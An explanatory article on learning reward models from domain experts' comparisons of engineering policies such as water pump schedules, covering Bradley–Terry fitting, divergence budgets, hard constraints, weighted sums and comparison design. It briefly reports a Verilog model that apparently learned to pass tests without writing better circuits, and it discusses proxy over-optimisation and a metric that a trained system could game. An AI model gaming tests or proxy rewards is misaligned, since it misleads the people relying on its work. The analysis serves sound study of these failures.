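# Training reward models from domain experts' judgements of engineering policies

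## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what changes for engineering policies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People look at pairs of the system's outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks and gives any new output a score. Training then pushes the system towards outputs that score well. Most people know the results from chat assistants, but early successes came in control. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used people's comparisons of short video clips to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

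The same method could be used for operational policies. An operational policy is a rule, schedule, controller or plan that determines how an engineered system runs, such as a pump schedule for a water network or a dispatch rule for a power grid. Few people can tell a good operational policy from a bad one, so the judgements have to come from expert raters, meaning practitioners qualified to make them. An organisation may have only a handful of these.

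### Collecting comparisons

A comparison is one rater's choice of the better of two candidates for the same situation. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the main reason to ask for choices is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) also point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a system that learns from demonstrations instead struggles to outperform the demonstrator.

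Christiano and colleagues showed raters pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. A rater could prefer one clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them, which removed the pair from the data. The raters were contractors with no special expertise. They received a task description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds per answer on average. The simulated robotics runs used 700 answers, less than an hour of work.

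Chat assistants needed much more human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers for the system to imitate, then ranked the system's outputs. The ranking data covered about 33,000 prompts. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of a model more than 100 times its size without this training.

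### Fitting the reward model

To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how choices arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring candidate a to candidate b depends only on the difference between their scores. In the form that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use, it is

P(a preferred to b) = σ((r(a) − r(b)) / β), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

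Here r is the score and β sets the noise in the rater's choices. The rater nearly always picks the higher-scoring candidate when β is small, and the choice approaches 50/50 as β grows.

Suppose schedule A scores 3.0 and schedule B scores 1.2, with β = 1 (the numbers come from an exercise from Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*). The difference is 1.8 and σ(1.8) is about 0.86, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 86 times in 100. With β = 2, the same scores give about 71 times in 100.

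Fitting runs this backwards. The choices are known and the scores are not, so one looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking the negative logarithm of that probability gives the usual loss:

L(r) = − Σ log σ((r(winner) − r(loser)) / β),

with one term for every comparison. If the rater did choose A, the term is −log 0.86, or 0.15. If the rater chose B, it is 1.95. The size of the correction follows the surprise: with β = 1, the slope of each term with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. An expected choice therefore moves the scores by a weight of 0.14 and an unexpected one by 0.86. A single slip by a rater on an easy pair can pull hard on the fit, and Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

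Doubling every score and β together doesn't change the formula's predictions, which is why many authors fix β at 1 and leave it out. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them either. Comparisons therefore determine which schedule is better and by roughly how much, but not the score above which a schedule is fit for service.

### Optimising against the score

The reward model's score is the proxy reward. The quality it is meant to stand for is the true reward, and the two never match exactly, so training that pursues the proxy too far can lower the true reward, a failure known as over-optimisation. The common restraint is to keep the trained system near its starting point. Write π₀ for the system before this stage and π for the system after it, each a probability distribution over outputs y for a given situation x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance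 between them:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), summed over all outputs y.

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as π piles probability onto outputs that π₀ rarely produced. Aouad and colleagues state the training problem as maximising the average proxy reward while the divergence stays below a limit K, the divergence budget. Much of the literature, including the survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, uses a penalty instead:

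maximise the average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The weight λ sets the penalty on divergence, and each value of λ leads to some amount of divergence. (Many authors write β for this weight too, so it is easily confused with the noise in the Bradley–Terry model.) Bista gives the exact solution, in which the best π multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

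Suppose the starting system proposes only schedules A and B from above, each half the time. We can then calculate the solution by arithmetic. We measure divergence in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Penalty weight λ | Chance of proposing A | Divergence spent (nats) | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.02 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.28 | 2.74 |
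| 0.5 | 97% | 0.57 | 2.95 |

The last column shows only the proxy reward. If the reward model ranks A and B in the wrong order, the system in these rows gets steadily worse as its score rises.

Best-of-N is a less demanding method that leaves the system's parameters unchanged. It generates N candidates and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With four draws from the two-schedule system, A appears at least once in 15 cases out of 16, so best-of-4 returns A 94% of the time, with a divergence of 0.46 nats from the original system. This is still optimisation, and the divergence grows with N. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N alongside the reweighting, though the preferences in their experiments came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people.

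### The trained model and the operating rule

The word "policy" has two meanings here. In reinforcement learning, it is a mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. A simulated robot needs only one mapping, because the network being trained also moves the joints. A language model that writes pump schedules involves two. The model maps a description of the situation to an entire schedule, which is its "action", and the schedule maps the hour of the day, and perhaps the level in a tank, to pump speeds. A machine-learning researcher would call the model the policy, while a water engineer would use the word for the schedule, which is the operational policy.

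Confusing the model with the schedules it proposes makes the divergence budget seem safer than it is. The budget limits how far the trained model's output probabilities move from the starting model's, regardless of the hydraulic effects. If the starting model proposed a schedule one time in ten, making it the trained model's only output uses log 10, or about 2.3 nats, of the budget. That figure is the same whether the schedule differs from the usual one by a few minutes of pumping or drains a tank every night.

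Having a language model propose the operating rule while something else controls the pumps has practical advantages. Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WaterAdmin*, describe earlier work in which language models write control rules as code or suggest schedules to human operators. They argue against letting such models issue control actions directly, because the models can propose physically infeasible actions, get stuck on poor solutions and respond too slowly for real-time control. A schedule written in advance at least leaves time for a person or program to inspect it.

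### An invented example: pump schedules for a water network

This example and its numbers are invented. A water utility wants a language model to propose pump schedules. Each evening the model receives the forecast demand, the tank levels, the electricity prices and a list of pumps out of service, and it proposes a speed for every pump in every hour of the next day. Six engineers know the network well enough to judge the proposals, and each can spend 30 hours doing so. An engineer needs 15 minutes to study two schedules, with plots of the resulting pressures and tank levels, and choose between them.

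That makes four comparisons an hour, 120 for each engineer and 720 in total, from 180 hours of skilled work. The total assumes that no two engineers judge the same pair, but the utility will want some overlap to find out whether they agree. The simulated robots were trained with a similar number of answers, which took a contractor less than an hour. Making one 15-minute comparison for each of the 33,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for a chat assistant would take 8,250 hours, about 46 times what the six engineers can give.

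### What carries over from chat assistants

The comparison model applies to engineering policies unchanged. It requires only two candidates and a choice between them, and the candidates can be paragraphs or schedules. Kaufmann and colleagues state it for trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions in a controlled system. The divergence budget also applies, with the limitation already described.

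Lambert stresses that comparisons work best on outputs of the model being trained, or of a closely related one, because different models generate different patterns. The utility's archived schedules are therefore a poor substitute for schedules the model proposes, and each later round of training needs new comparisons, which must come out of the same 720.

Lambert also notes that the chosen answer is often only the better of the available answers, and that a model can learn from a well-labelled pair even when both answers are wrong. This is mostly convenient for a chat assistant, but an engineer who compares two schedules that both let pressure fall too low will still pick one, and the reward model will score it higher. Since the scores have no zero point, a high score alone doesn't show that a schedule is acceptable.

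### What changes for engineering policies

A rater can often judge a chat answer by reading it, but nobody can judge a pump schedule by reading it alone. A schedule's quality depends on how the network performs under it, on mild days and in heatwaves, with all the pumps working and with one broken. In reinforcement learning, the value of a policy is its average return, where the return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory and the average is taken over the starting states and everything that may happen afterwards. A rater sees only a few of these trajectories. If the utility shows its engineers only mild days, the reward model will learn very little from their comparisons about how schedules perform in heatwaves.

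Engineers often have simulators, which developers of chat assistants mostly lack. Water engineers usually use EPANET, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) calls the standard for the field. A simulator can even supply the whole reward. *NetArena* (2025) describes training a small language model on computer network faults in an emulator, without raters. The model received 100 points for a correct fix, 10 for a valid diagnostic command and minus 100 for an invalid one.

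Wen and colleagues likewise trained their pump-and-valve controller on simulated results alone, using a benchmark network of 97 nodes, a target pressure of 60 psi and limits of 20 and 100 psi. Their best version used 0.85 megawatt-hours per hour, against 30.01 for EPANET's built-in rules. It broke the upper pressure limit 7.57% of the time and the lower limit 14.95% of the time, compared with 93.49% and 3.09% for the built-in rules. The simulator computes these figures, but they don't show whether lower energy use and fewer high pressures are worth more frequent low ones. In the study, the designers' choice of weights and penalties determined that trade-off.

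Expert judgement is well suited to trade-offs of this kind. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) argues for preference-based rewards in optical networks because two solutions may both meet the technical constraints and still differ in robustness, operational risk or effect on service. The paper does not test this argument with an experiment.

Engineering failures are rare and expensive, so comparisons provide few examples of them. Suppose a type of schedule goes badly wrong on one day in 500. If each of the 720 comparisons shows one simulated day for each of two such schedules, the engineers see 1,440 days and about three failures. A reward model cannot learn much about a failure from three examples, and a utility cannot let more failures happen just to collect data. Bista sensibly proposes using preferences for soft judgement and formal methods for hard safety. In Bista's network operations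 scenario, operators compare two pieces of advice on an incident, one to reroute traffic aggressively and one to shift it gradually, and prefer the gradual shift. Separate hard checks reject any advice that breaks the limits on service quality. The scenario is an illustration with no actual operators, data or trained model, so the proposal is supported by argument rather than experiment.

The last difference is the supply of raters. Developers of chat assistants can buy judgements. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. The utility has no second group of engineers. It also loses a useful check. Ouyang and colleagues showed their system's outputs to contractors who had supplied no training data, and who preferred them about as often as the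 original raters did. To repeat that test, the utility would have to leave one engineer's 120 comparisons out of the training data.

Even then, the sixth engineer works in the same control room as the other five. Ouyang and colleagues describe their result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and six engineers from one control room are a much narrower group. If all six dislike running tanks low, out of habit or because of one bad night years ago, the reward model will learn to score schedules lower for it, and measuring how often the engineers agree won't reveal this shared dislike.

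## Deciding what to test automatically and what to ask the experts

The utility's six engineers can make 720 comparisons, and a simulator can check far more schedules than that, so there is little reason to use a comparison on something the simulator can settle. To divide the work, the utility first has to define a good schedule. Four criteria cover most of the definition: correctness, efficiency, robustness and practicality.

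### The four criteria

An operational policy is correct if it does its job without breaking any of the system's limits. A pump schedule has to meet demand, keep pressures and tank levels in range, and not use any pump that is out of service. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) describes a real utility with four pumps and two tanks, which together hold 16,000 cubic metres at a maximum level of 10 metres. The operators keep at least 3 metres in the tanks for unexpected situations, or about 4,800 cubic metres if the tanks have straight sides. A simulator can check whether a schedule lets the level drop below 3 metres, but not whether 3 metres is the right reserve, because that is an engineer's judgement.

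Efficiency is how much energy, money or other resources the service uses. A computer can calculate it, but the calculation needs care. *Polyhedral Relaxations for Optimal Pump Scheduling of Potable Water Distribution Networks* (2022) minimises the electricity bill while requiring every tank to end the period with at least as much water as it started with. Without this condition, a schedule could reduce its bill by emptying the tanks, and refilling them would add to the next day's bill.

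Robustness is how well the policy performs when conditions differ from the forecast. A simulator can rerun the schedule with 20% more demand, or with a pump failing at six in the evening. Engineers have to choose which failures to simulate, and they have to judge the ones the simulator doesn't model, such as a valve that tends to stick.

Practicality is whether the staff and equipment can sustain the policy day after day. For the pumps, it includes wear, ease of hand-over between shifts, and recoverability, meaning how easily the staff can get the network back to normal after a fault. These are mostly matters of judgement, though a computer can check some aspects. *Polyhedral Relaxations* puts maintenance at roughly 10% of a pump's lifetime cost and notes that frequent switching shortens a pump's life, so its model limits the number of starts and sets a minimum running time. A computer can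 easily count starts, but it takes someone who has worked with a particular pump to know, for example, that it has a bad bearing and shouldn't start twice in one night.

| Criterion | What a simulator or calculation settles | What an engineer judges |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Tank levels, pressures, use of unavailable pumps | Whether the limits are the right ones |
| Efficiency | Energy used and its cost | Whether a saving is worth the trouble it causes |
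| Robustness | Results under chosen failures and demands | Which failures to try, and those the model leaves out |
| Practicality | Number of starts, hours until the reserve runs out | Wear on a particular pump, ease of hand-over, whether a crew could recover in time |

The last row shows that one criterion can need both an automatic test and an expert's judgement. A simulator can simulate a pump failure in each hour of the schedule and record how long the tank takes to reach 3 metres. If it takes four hours, an engineer still has to judge whether the night crew could find the fault and start another pump in that time.

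### Rejecting unsafe candidates first

Once the utility has these separate results, it needs a way to combine them. The simplest is to make some of them hard constraints. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Next-Generation Wireless Network Management*, give the general form for optimisation in wireless networks, and it applies equally to pumps:

maximise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i and hⱼ(x) = 0 for every j.

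Here x is the candidate, f is its score, and g and h express the limits. For the tank, g(x) is 3 minus the lowest level in metres. A schedule that lets the level fall to 2.4 metres has g = 0.6, so the program discards it. A schedule with a lowest level of 3.2 metres has g = −0.2, so the program goes on to score it. Because the limit is not part of the score, a schedule cannot make up for breaking it by saving electricity.

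Filtering out unsafe schedules first also means that no engineer has to choose between two unusable ones. But the reward model is then never trained on unsafe schedules, so its scores for them are guesses. The utility must therefore run the filter wherever it uses the reward model, including when it trains the scheduling system and when the finished system proposes schedules.

However, hard constraints don't measure how badly a schedule fails. One that reaches 2.99 metres fails in the same way as one that empties the tank, so if nearly every early candidate fails, the system in training gets little indication of how to improve.

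### How a weighted sum can buy an unsafe schedule

A weighted sum gives that indication, because it scores every candidate:

r(x) = Σ ωᵢ zᵢ(x),

where each zᵢ is a measurement and ωᵢ is its weight. Suppose the utility subtracts the daily energy cost in dollars and a penalty for each metre that the tank falls below 3 metres. The schedules and prices here are invented.

| Schedule | Energy cost | Lowest level | Score, penalty 100 per metre | Score, penalty 250 per metre | Same, after electricity prices double |
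|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 3.2 m | −900 | −900 | −1,800 |
| B | $700 | 1.5 m | −850 | −1,075 | −1,775 |
| C | $450 | 1.0 m | −650 | −950 | −1,400 |

Only A is safe. With a penalty of 100 per metre, A comes last and C, the least safe option, comes first because its $450 saving exceeds its penalty of 200. Raising the penalty to 250 per metre puts A first. If electricity prices then double, C wins again, even though the weights haven't changed. A large enough penalty would fix this case too, but with any finite penalty per metre, a large enough saving can still outweigh some shortfall. The pump-and-valve controller that Wen and colleagues trained made a similar trade-off, saving energy but causing low pressures more often.

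Weighted sums are reasonable where the utility would trade one thing for the other, such as accepting a few extra pump starts to save energy. But if one of the terms is a reward model fitted to engineers' choices, and the engineers saw the energy bills when they compared schedules, their choices already reflect cost. Adding a separate cost term then counts it twice.

### Ranking the criteria

Engineers often find it easier to say which criterion matters more than to say how much more. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, built a method called HERON on this observation. A person puts the measurements in order of importance, and a program uses the order to compare pairs of candidates. At level l it applies this rule:

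- prefer candidate 1 if z_l(1) > z_l(2) + δ_l;
- prefer candidate 2 if z_l(2) > z_l(1) + δ_l;
- otherwise call it a tie and move to the next measurement.

The margin δ_l prevents a trivial difference in a measurement from deciding which candidate is preferred. Bukharin and colleagues set it to one standard deviation of the measurement across their data. If the candidates tie on every measurement, the program drops the pair. It then fits a reward model to the remaining choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, as if a person had made them.

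For example, a program might compare schedules on tank level first and cost second, with margins of 0.5 metres and $50. Schedule A reaches 3.2 metres and C reaches 1.0, so A wins on level and the program doesn't compare their costs. Doubling the price of electricity would not change that result. Two schedules that reach 3.2 and 3.5 metres are within the 0.5-metre margin, so they tie on level and the cheaper one wins if it saves more than $50.

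Bukharin and colleagues tested HERON on a simulated grid of four traffic intersections with six measurements, including queue length and waiting time. Its controllers did better than those trained on weighted sums. They even did better than controllers trained on the reward used for the final evaluation, a weighted sum designed by earlier researchers. When the researchers changed the cars' speed halfway through training, HERON's controllers still performed well, while those trained on weighted sums were sensitive to the change. An automatic search for good weights also produced strong controllers, but it took 5 to 15 times as many tuning runs. The gains in writing code were small. HERON solved 1.72% of problems at the first attempt against 1.71% for the best rival, and 10.19% against 9.81% with 50 attempts. In the traffic and coding tests people supplied only the ranking, so the results don't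 show whether a traffic engineer would prefer HERON's controllers.

The margins cause two difficulties for a utility. Schedules that reach 3.2 and 2.8 metres tie on level, so the second can win on cost even though it breaks the 3-metre limit. Margins can also make the choices circular. Suppose X reaches 3.1 metres and costs $700, Y reaches 3.5 metres and costs $800, and Z reaches 3.9 metres and costs $900. X beats Y on cost, Y beats Z on cost, and Z beats X on level. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices, so the reward model must get at least one wrong. The ranking shapes the training labels but doesn't guarantee that the model fitted to them will follow it. The 3-metre limit should stay a hard constraint even when tank level ranks first.

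Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that HERON also needs several measurements that take little computation and that somebody can rank by importance. No such measurement exists for ease of hand-over. On simulated robots, where the measurements had no clear order, HERON still matched or beat the weighted sums, but on one of the four tasks it fell well short of the true reward, scoring 0.62 against 0.94.

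### Letting test results make the choices

When correctness is most of what matters, test results can replace the rater entirely. For example, engineers check digital circuits described in the Verilog language with a test bench, a program that feeds signals into a simulation of the circuit and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A circuit isn't an operational policy, but an engineer has to see it run to judge it, as with a pump schedule.

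In *VERIRL*, Teng, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected about 53,000 Verilog problems and had a language model write 5 to 10 test benches for each. A second language model wrote ten candidate designs per problem, and each design's score was the fraction of tests it passed. The researchers paired two designs for training only if the better one passed more than 80% of its tests, the worse one passed at least one, and their scores differed by more than 40 percentage points.

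Most early designs failed almost all their tests, which left only 65,000 pairs. Teng and colleagues sent designs that passed fewer than 20% of their tests back to the model with the error messages, and replaced each original score with the average score of its repaired versions. Three rounds of this raised the total to about 240,000 pairs. At 15 minutes a pair, engineers would have needed 60,000 hours to compare that many. Rescoring makes the scores less accurate, because a broken design can get a good score from later repairs.

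The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the pairs and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. On a benchmark of 156 human-written problems, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 31.0% to 69.3%. Reinforcement learning with neither the rescoring nor a separate adjustment to how much each example counts reached 53.2%. Another table in the paper gives a final figure of 76.3%, so the exact gain is uncertain.

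Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reported smaller gains from a smaller experiment in *Insights from Verification*. They produced 6,704 working test benches and asked each of six models for two designs per problem. They discarded any pair in which a design failed to compile and preferred the design that passed more tests. This left 1,782 to 2,267 pairs per model, about three times what the water engineers could supply. They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model without fitting a separate reward model. First-attempt success on a benchmark of 29 designs rose by 0.3 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

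Wang, Yao and colleagues also tried using the pass rate itself as the reward. On a larger version of the benchmark, one model's first-attempt success rate fell from 49.8% to 49.3%, while training on pairs raised it to 52.4%. They suspect that the model learned to pass tests without writing better circuits. The training algorithm or its settings may also explain the drop, since the same algorithm made the model worse with three other rewards that didn't involve tests.

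### Turning unwritten standards into measurements

Some of what experts judge by eye can be measured if someone defines it. Kahng, Kundu and Pramanik (2026) did this in *MAGE* for macro placement, which means arranging large ready-made blocks, such as memories, on a chip. Experienced designers follow rules they rarely write down. They put blocks along the edges, stack blocks of matching size, turn the connecting pins towards open space, leave room near the chip's inputs and outputs, avoid small useless gaps, and keep the remaining space in one piece.

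The researchers wrote these down as six principles and derived four scores from them, each between 0 and 1. The score for useless gaps, which they call pockets, is the simplest:

S_pocket = 1 − A_pocket / A_free,

where A_free is all the area that the blocks leave free and A_pocket is the part of it too narrow or too small to use. If 10% of the free area lies in such pockets, the score is 0.9. The other scores measure jagged outlines, the shape of the free space, and alignment, and the overall "human-likeness" score is the plain average of the four. Two requirements stay outside the average as hard constraints: every block must lie inside the chip area, and no two blocks may overlap. Other researchers have learned placement rewards from expert layouts instead, but here the experts' standards enter as written rules.

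MAGE, the placement tool built around these rules, scored 6% higher on human-likeness than the human expert did, so the score clearly doesn't fully measure human-likeness. Kahng and colleagues explain that an expert accepts a slightly uneven outline to gain something else, such as better access to the pins. They describe the scores as proxies and warn that some good expert layouts will score poorly. The scores are still somewhat informative, since layouts with higher human-likeness scores tended to have better signal timing, but the correlation was modest, at about 0.4.

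The utility could do the same for hand-over by counting pump switches within half an hour of a shift change. The engineers would probably agree that fewer is better, but a system trained hard on that count might move every switch to 31 minutes before the change. That would lower the count but annoy both shifts. Experts therefore still need to check what a measurement rewards, even when it is derived from their judgement. Written rubrics and AI graders, which also apply expert judgement more widely, need the same check.

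### Leaving the trade-off adjustable

Engineers may agree on the measurements but disagree about the weights, or want different weights on different days. A controller can be trained so that the weights can be set later. Adam and Schmidtner (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, trained traffic-light controllers that choose the next green phase based on traffic conditions and a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much bus delay matters relative to delay for all vehicles. They varied the weight during training so that the same controller learned to act under every setting, and an operator can change the weight without retraining the controller.

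For safety, a green light must last between 20 and 50 seconds. A separate layer of the program ignores any request that would break this rule, however much weight bus priority is given.

At a simulated New York intersection, raising w from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the average bus delay from 16.6 to 11.3 seconds. It raised the average delay for other vehicles from 10.1 to 12.3 seconds, and the delay for the most delayed tenth of them from 57.9 to 61.5 seconds. That looks like a fair exchange. At one Chicago intersection, the same change cut the bus delay by only 3.5 seconds, but added 7.9 seconds to the average delay for other vehicles and 33 seconds for the most delayed tenth.

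The method did not work everywhere. Adam and Schmidtner trained a separate controller for each of 13 simulated intersections, and at another one in Chicago the controller did not beat a simple rule-based system on both kinds of delay at any of the 11 settings tried. They had tuned the training settings on this intersection, so unfamiliarity with it doesn't explain the failure. They advise treating w as a "bounded knob" and reserving high bus priority for exceptional cases.

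A duty engineer could use such a knob to trade energy cost against pump starts, favouring fewer starts in a week when a pump is in poor condition. The six engineers would then not have to agree on a single exchange rate between the two, but they would still have to decide how far the knob may turn. In the traffic study, no transit agency or road user had a say in that limit.

### What tests miss and what experts miss

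Automatic tests cover only what someone thought to specify. The operators in *The Pump Scheduling Problem* fill the tank before the daily peak and then let the level fall, partly to exchange the water and keep it fresh. A check on the 3-metre limit would pass a schedule that kept the tank full all day and let the water go stale. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their test benches don't guarantee coverage of every function. They also corrected each test bench until it agreed with a reference design, and the reference designs came from a dataset generated by language models. If a reference contains a mistake, its test bench will mark correct designs as wrong.

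In chip placement, for example, MAGE gives a vision-language model pictures of each layout as well as the numbers. When Kahng and colleagues removed the pictures for two designs, the total of all timing violations grew by 133% on average, while the human-likeness score fell by only 4.2%. The pictures evidently revealed problems that barely affected the four scores.

One argument for automatic tests is that experts miss faults too, and tests catch some of them. Teng and colleagues describe a circuit that reset immediately instead of waiting for the next clock tick because of one misplaced signal. The code compiled without errors, but the design passed only 3 of its 10 tests. A tired engineer could easily miss the fault. On the three chips for which Kahng and colleagues had an expert's layout, MAGE reduced the worst timing violation by 18.3% and the total by 72.5%, so even a skilled designer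 had left considerable room for improvement. Neither study measured how many faults engineers miss when asked to look for them, which would test the argument directly.

Both points can be true, and together they favour running every available test before asking an engineer anything. An engineer looking at plots may well miss a ten-minute pressure drop at one junction that a simulator will catch. When an engineer then rejects a schedule that passed every check, the utility should ask why. If the engineer says the water sits in the tank too long, a programmer can add a limit on water age, and engineers no longer need to compare schedules on that point. If the engineer says the night shift would struggle to run the schedule, the utility still needs engineers to compare schedules for that problem.

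## Designing the comparison an expert is asked to make

After the automatic checks, the utility has pairs of schedules in which both schedules respect every limit. An engineer then has about 15 minutes per pair to choose between them. The engineer can judge only the information on the screen and answer only the questions on the form, so the screen and the form determine what the reward model can learn.

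### What the engineer sees

The most direct option is to show the rule itself, which here is a grid with a speed for every pump in every hour. The grid gives the whole rule, but the engineer has to work out its effects mentally. A simulated run shows those effects as curves of tank level and pressure, but only for the days simulated. Summary figures, such as the energy cost and the lowest tank level, are quicker to read and can cover several situations, but they leave out anything nobody thought to measure.

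A rule for allocating donor hearts is also an operational policy. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare such rules by their results alone. Earlier researchers had asked people which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends, and that people should say what they want the system to achieve while an optimiser finds the rule that achieves it.

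Respondents saw a table of six results, including life years gained per donor and the distance each heart travels, with a column for the difference between the two options. In one pair, option B raised one-year survival on the waiting list from 53.5% to 67.4%, which the table also gave as 692 fewer deaths a year. The 26 respondents, from academic communities, answered about 40 questions each. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the six results to each person's answers, and it matched 75.8% of that person's answers on ten further pairs.

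For pumps, the argument about means and ends is only partly right. If pump 3 has a bad bearing, an engineer will object to a second start in one night even when every result in the table looks fine. The utility could show the table of results first and keep the curves and the hourly grid one click away. It should also take the results from simulations of real schedules. Zilberstein and colleagues generated combinations of results that might not be achievable under any actual rule, and an engineer who sees an impossibly cheap schedule might well stop taking the questions seriously.

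### Choosing situations that expose rare failures

If a schedule fails on a fraction p of days, independently from one day to the next, a run of n days contains at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a schedule fails on one day in 500, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1.4% in a week-long run, 6% in a month and 52% in a year. The run would have to last about 1,500 days for the chance to reach 95%. An engineer who studies a week of each schedule will nearly always see both work, and will choose the cheaper or tidier one.

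A program therefore has to look for the failures first. In a network with four pumps, stopping each pump in each hour of the day at three levels of demand takes 288 simulated runs per schedule. The program can run both schedules through all 288 situations and pick one where their results clearly differ. The engineer then sees how both schedules perform on an ordinary day and in that situation. Engineers should also add situations from memory.

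The screen should show how both schedules perform in the same stressed situation. If it showed each schedule's own worst case, the engineer would partly be comparing the emergencies instead of the schedules. The screen should also state how often the situation occurs, because a pump failure that happens twice a year deserves less weight than one that happens every week. The program must store the situation with the engineer's answer, or the reward model will treat a choice about a pump failure as a choice about an ordinary day.

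Some evidence suggests that choosing the situations deliberately helps. *CRED* (2026) describes a method that designs the environments in which people compare robot behaviours. In a tabletop task, the rewards learned this way had a median correlation of 0.97 with the correct reward, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. The participants followed instructions that defined the correct reward, and the task involved ordinary trade-offs, so the study doesn't show how well the method finds rare failures.

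### Choices, scores, rankings and corrections

Comparisons are only one kind of feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions, including what the person intends and whether the judgement is absolute or relative. In its terms, a score is an absolute evaluation, while a choice or a ranking is a relative one. An engineer who corrects a schedule is instructing the system, and one who says "never start pump 3 twice in a night" is describing a general rule.

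The timings in this table are invented. They assume six minutes to study each schedule and three to decide between two, so a choice takes the usual 15 minutes. Scoring a schedule takes one more minute, editing one takes 15, and writing a reason takes two. Sorting four schedules takes up to five decisions.

| Answer | Time | Pairs obtained | Pairs per hour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 15 min | 1 | 4.0 | Doesn't show how good either schedule is |
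| Scores for four | 28 min | up to 6 | up to 12.9 | Anchoring and a shifting scale |
| Ranking of four | 39 min | 6 | 9.2 | One misread schedule can spoil three pairs |
| Correction | 21 min | 1 | 2.9 | The new schedule stays close to the old one |
| Choice with a reason | 17 min | 1, plus the reason | 3.5 | Somebody has to interpret the reason |

Scores seem to make the best use of an engineer's time, but only if the engineer applies the scale consistently throughout the day. Anchoring, in which an earlier score pulls later ones towards it, makes that unlikely. An average schedule might get 6 out of 10 just after one that scored 9, but only 4 just after one that scored 2. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that eight participants often gave different ratings to runs with comparable true returns. Still, systems trained on these ratings did nearly as well as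 systems trained on simulated ones.

Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone trains on choices and keeps ratings as supplementary data. The usual justification is that people find choosing easier than rating, which *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes as an assumption.

Ranking schedules avoids the scale. A ranking of k schedules implies k(k − 1)/2 pairs, as *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) notes in a study with simulated annotators. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to pairs taken from users' rankings of robot behaviours. The six pairs from a ranking of four schedules carry less information than six separate choices, because the pairs depend on each other. Four schedules have only 24 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most 4.6 bits, while six separate choices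 could carry six. Ranking still yields about 7 bits an hour, compared with 4 for single choices.

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), raters chose between whole groups of robot videos that a program had sorted by similarity. They gave 86.7% more preferences than with single pairs, and the paper also reports lower error rates. This method is harder for the utility to use because a person can judge a walking robot at a glance, but not a pump schedule.

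Corrections are slow, and the engineer's edits are anchored to the schedule on the screen. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also proves that comparisons can rule out more wrong rewards than corrections can. The proof relies on comparing runs that start from different conditions, whereas a corrected run starts from the same conditions as the original. The utility's engineers compare schedules for the same evening, so they wouldn't get this advantage. The main reason to ask them for choices instead of corrections is therefore that choices are faster. A correction is still useful when both schedules in a pair are poor, since it gives the system a better example than either.

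### Asking for reasons

A choice doesn't show the reason for it, so if the chosen schedule was cheaper and also had fewer pump starts, the reward model can't learn from that choice which of the two mattered. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) tried to solve this by asking for a reason after each choice. Forty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of videos of a simulated robot moving among people. Half of the workers also had an optional text box with the request "Please describe why you preferred video A/B".

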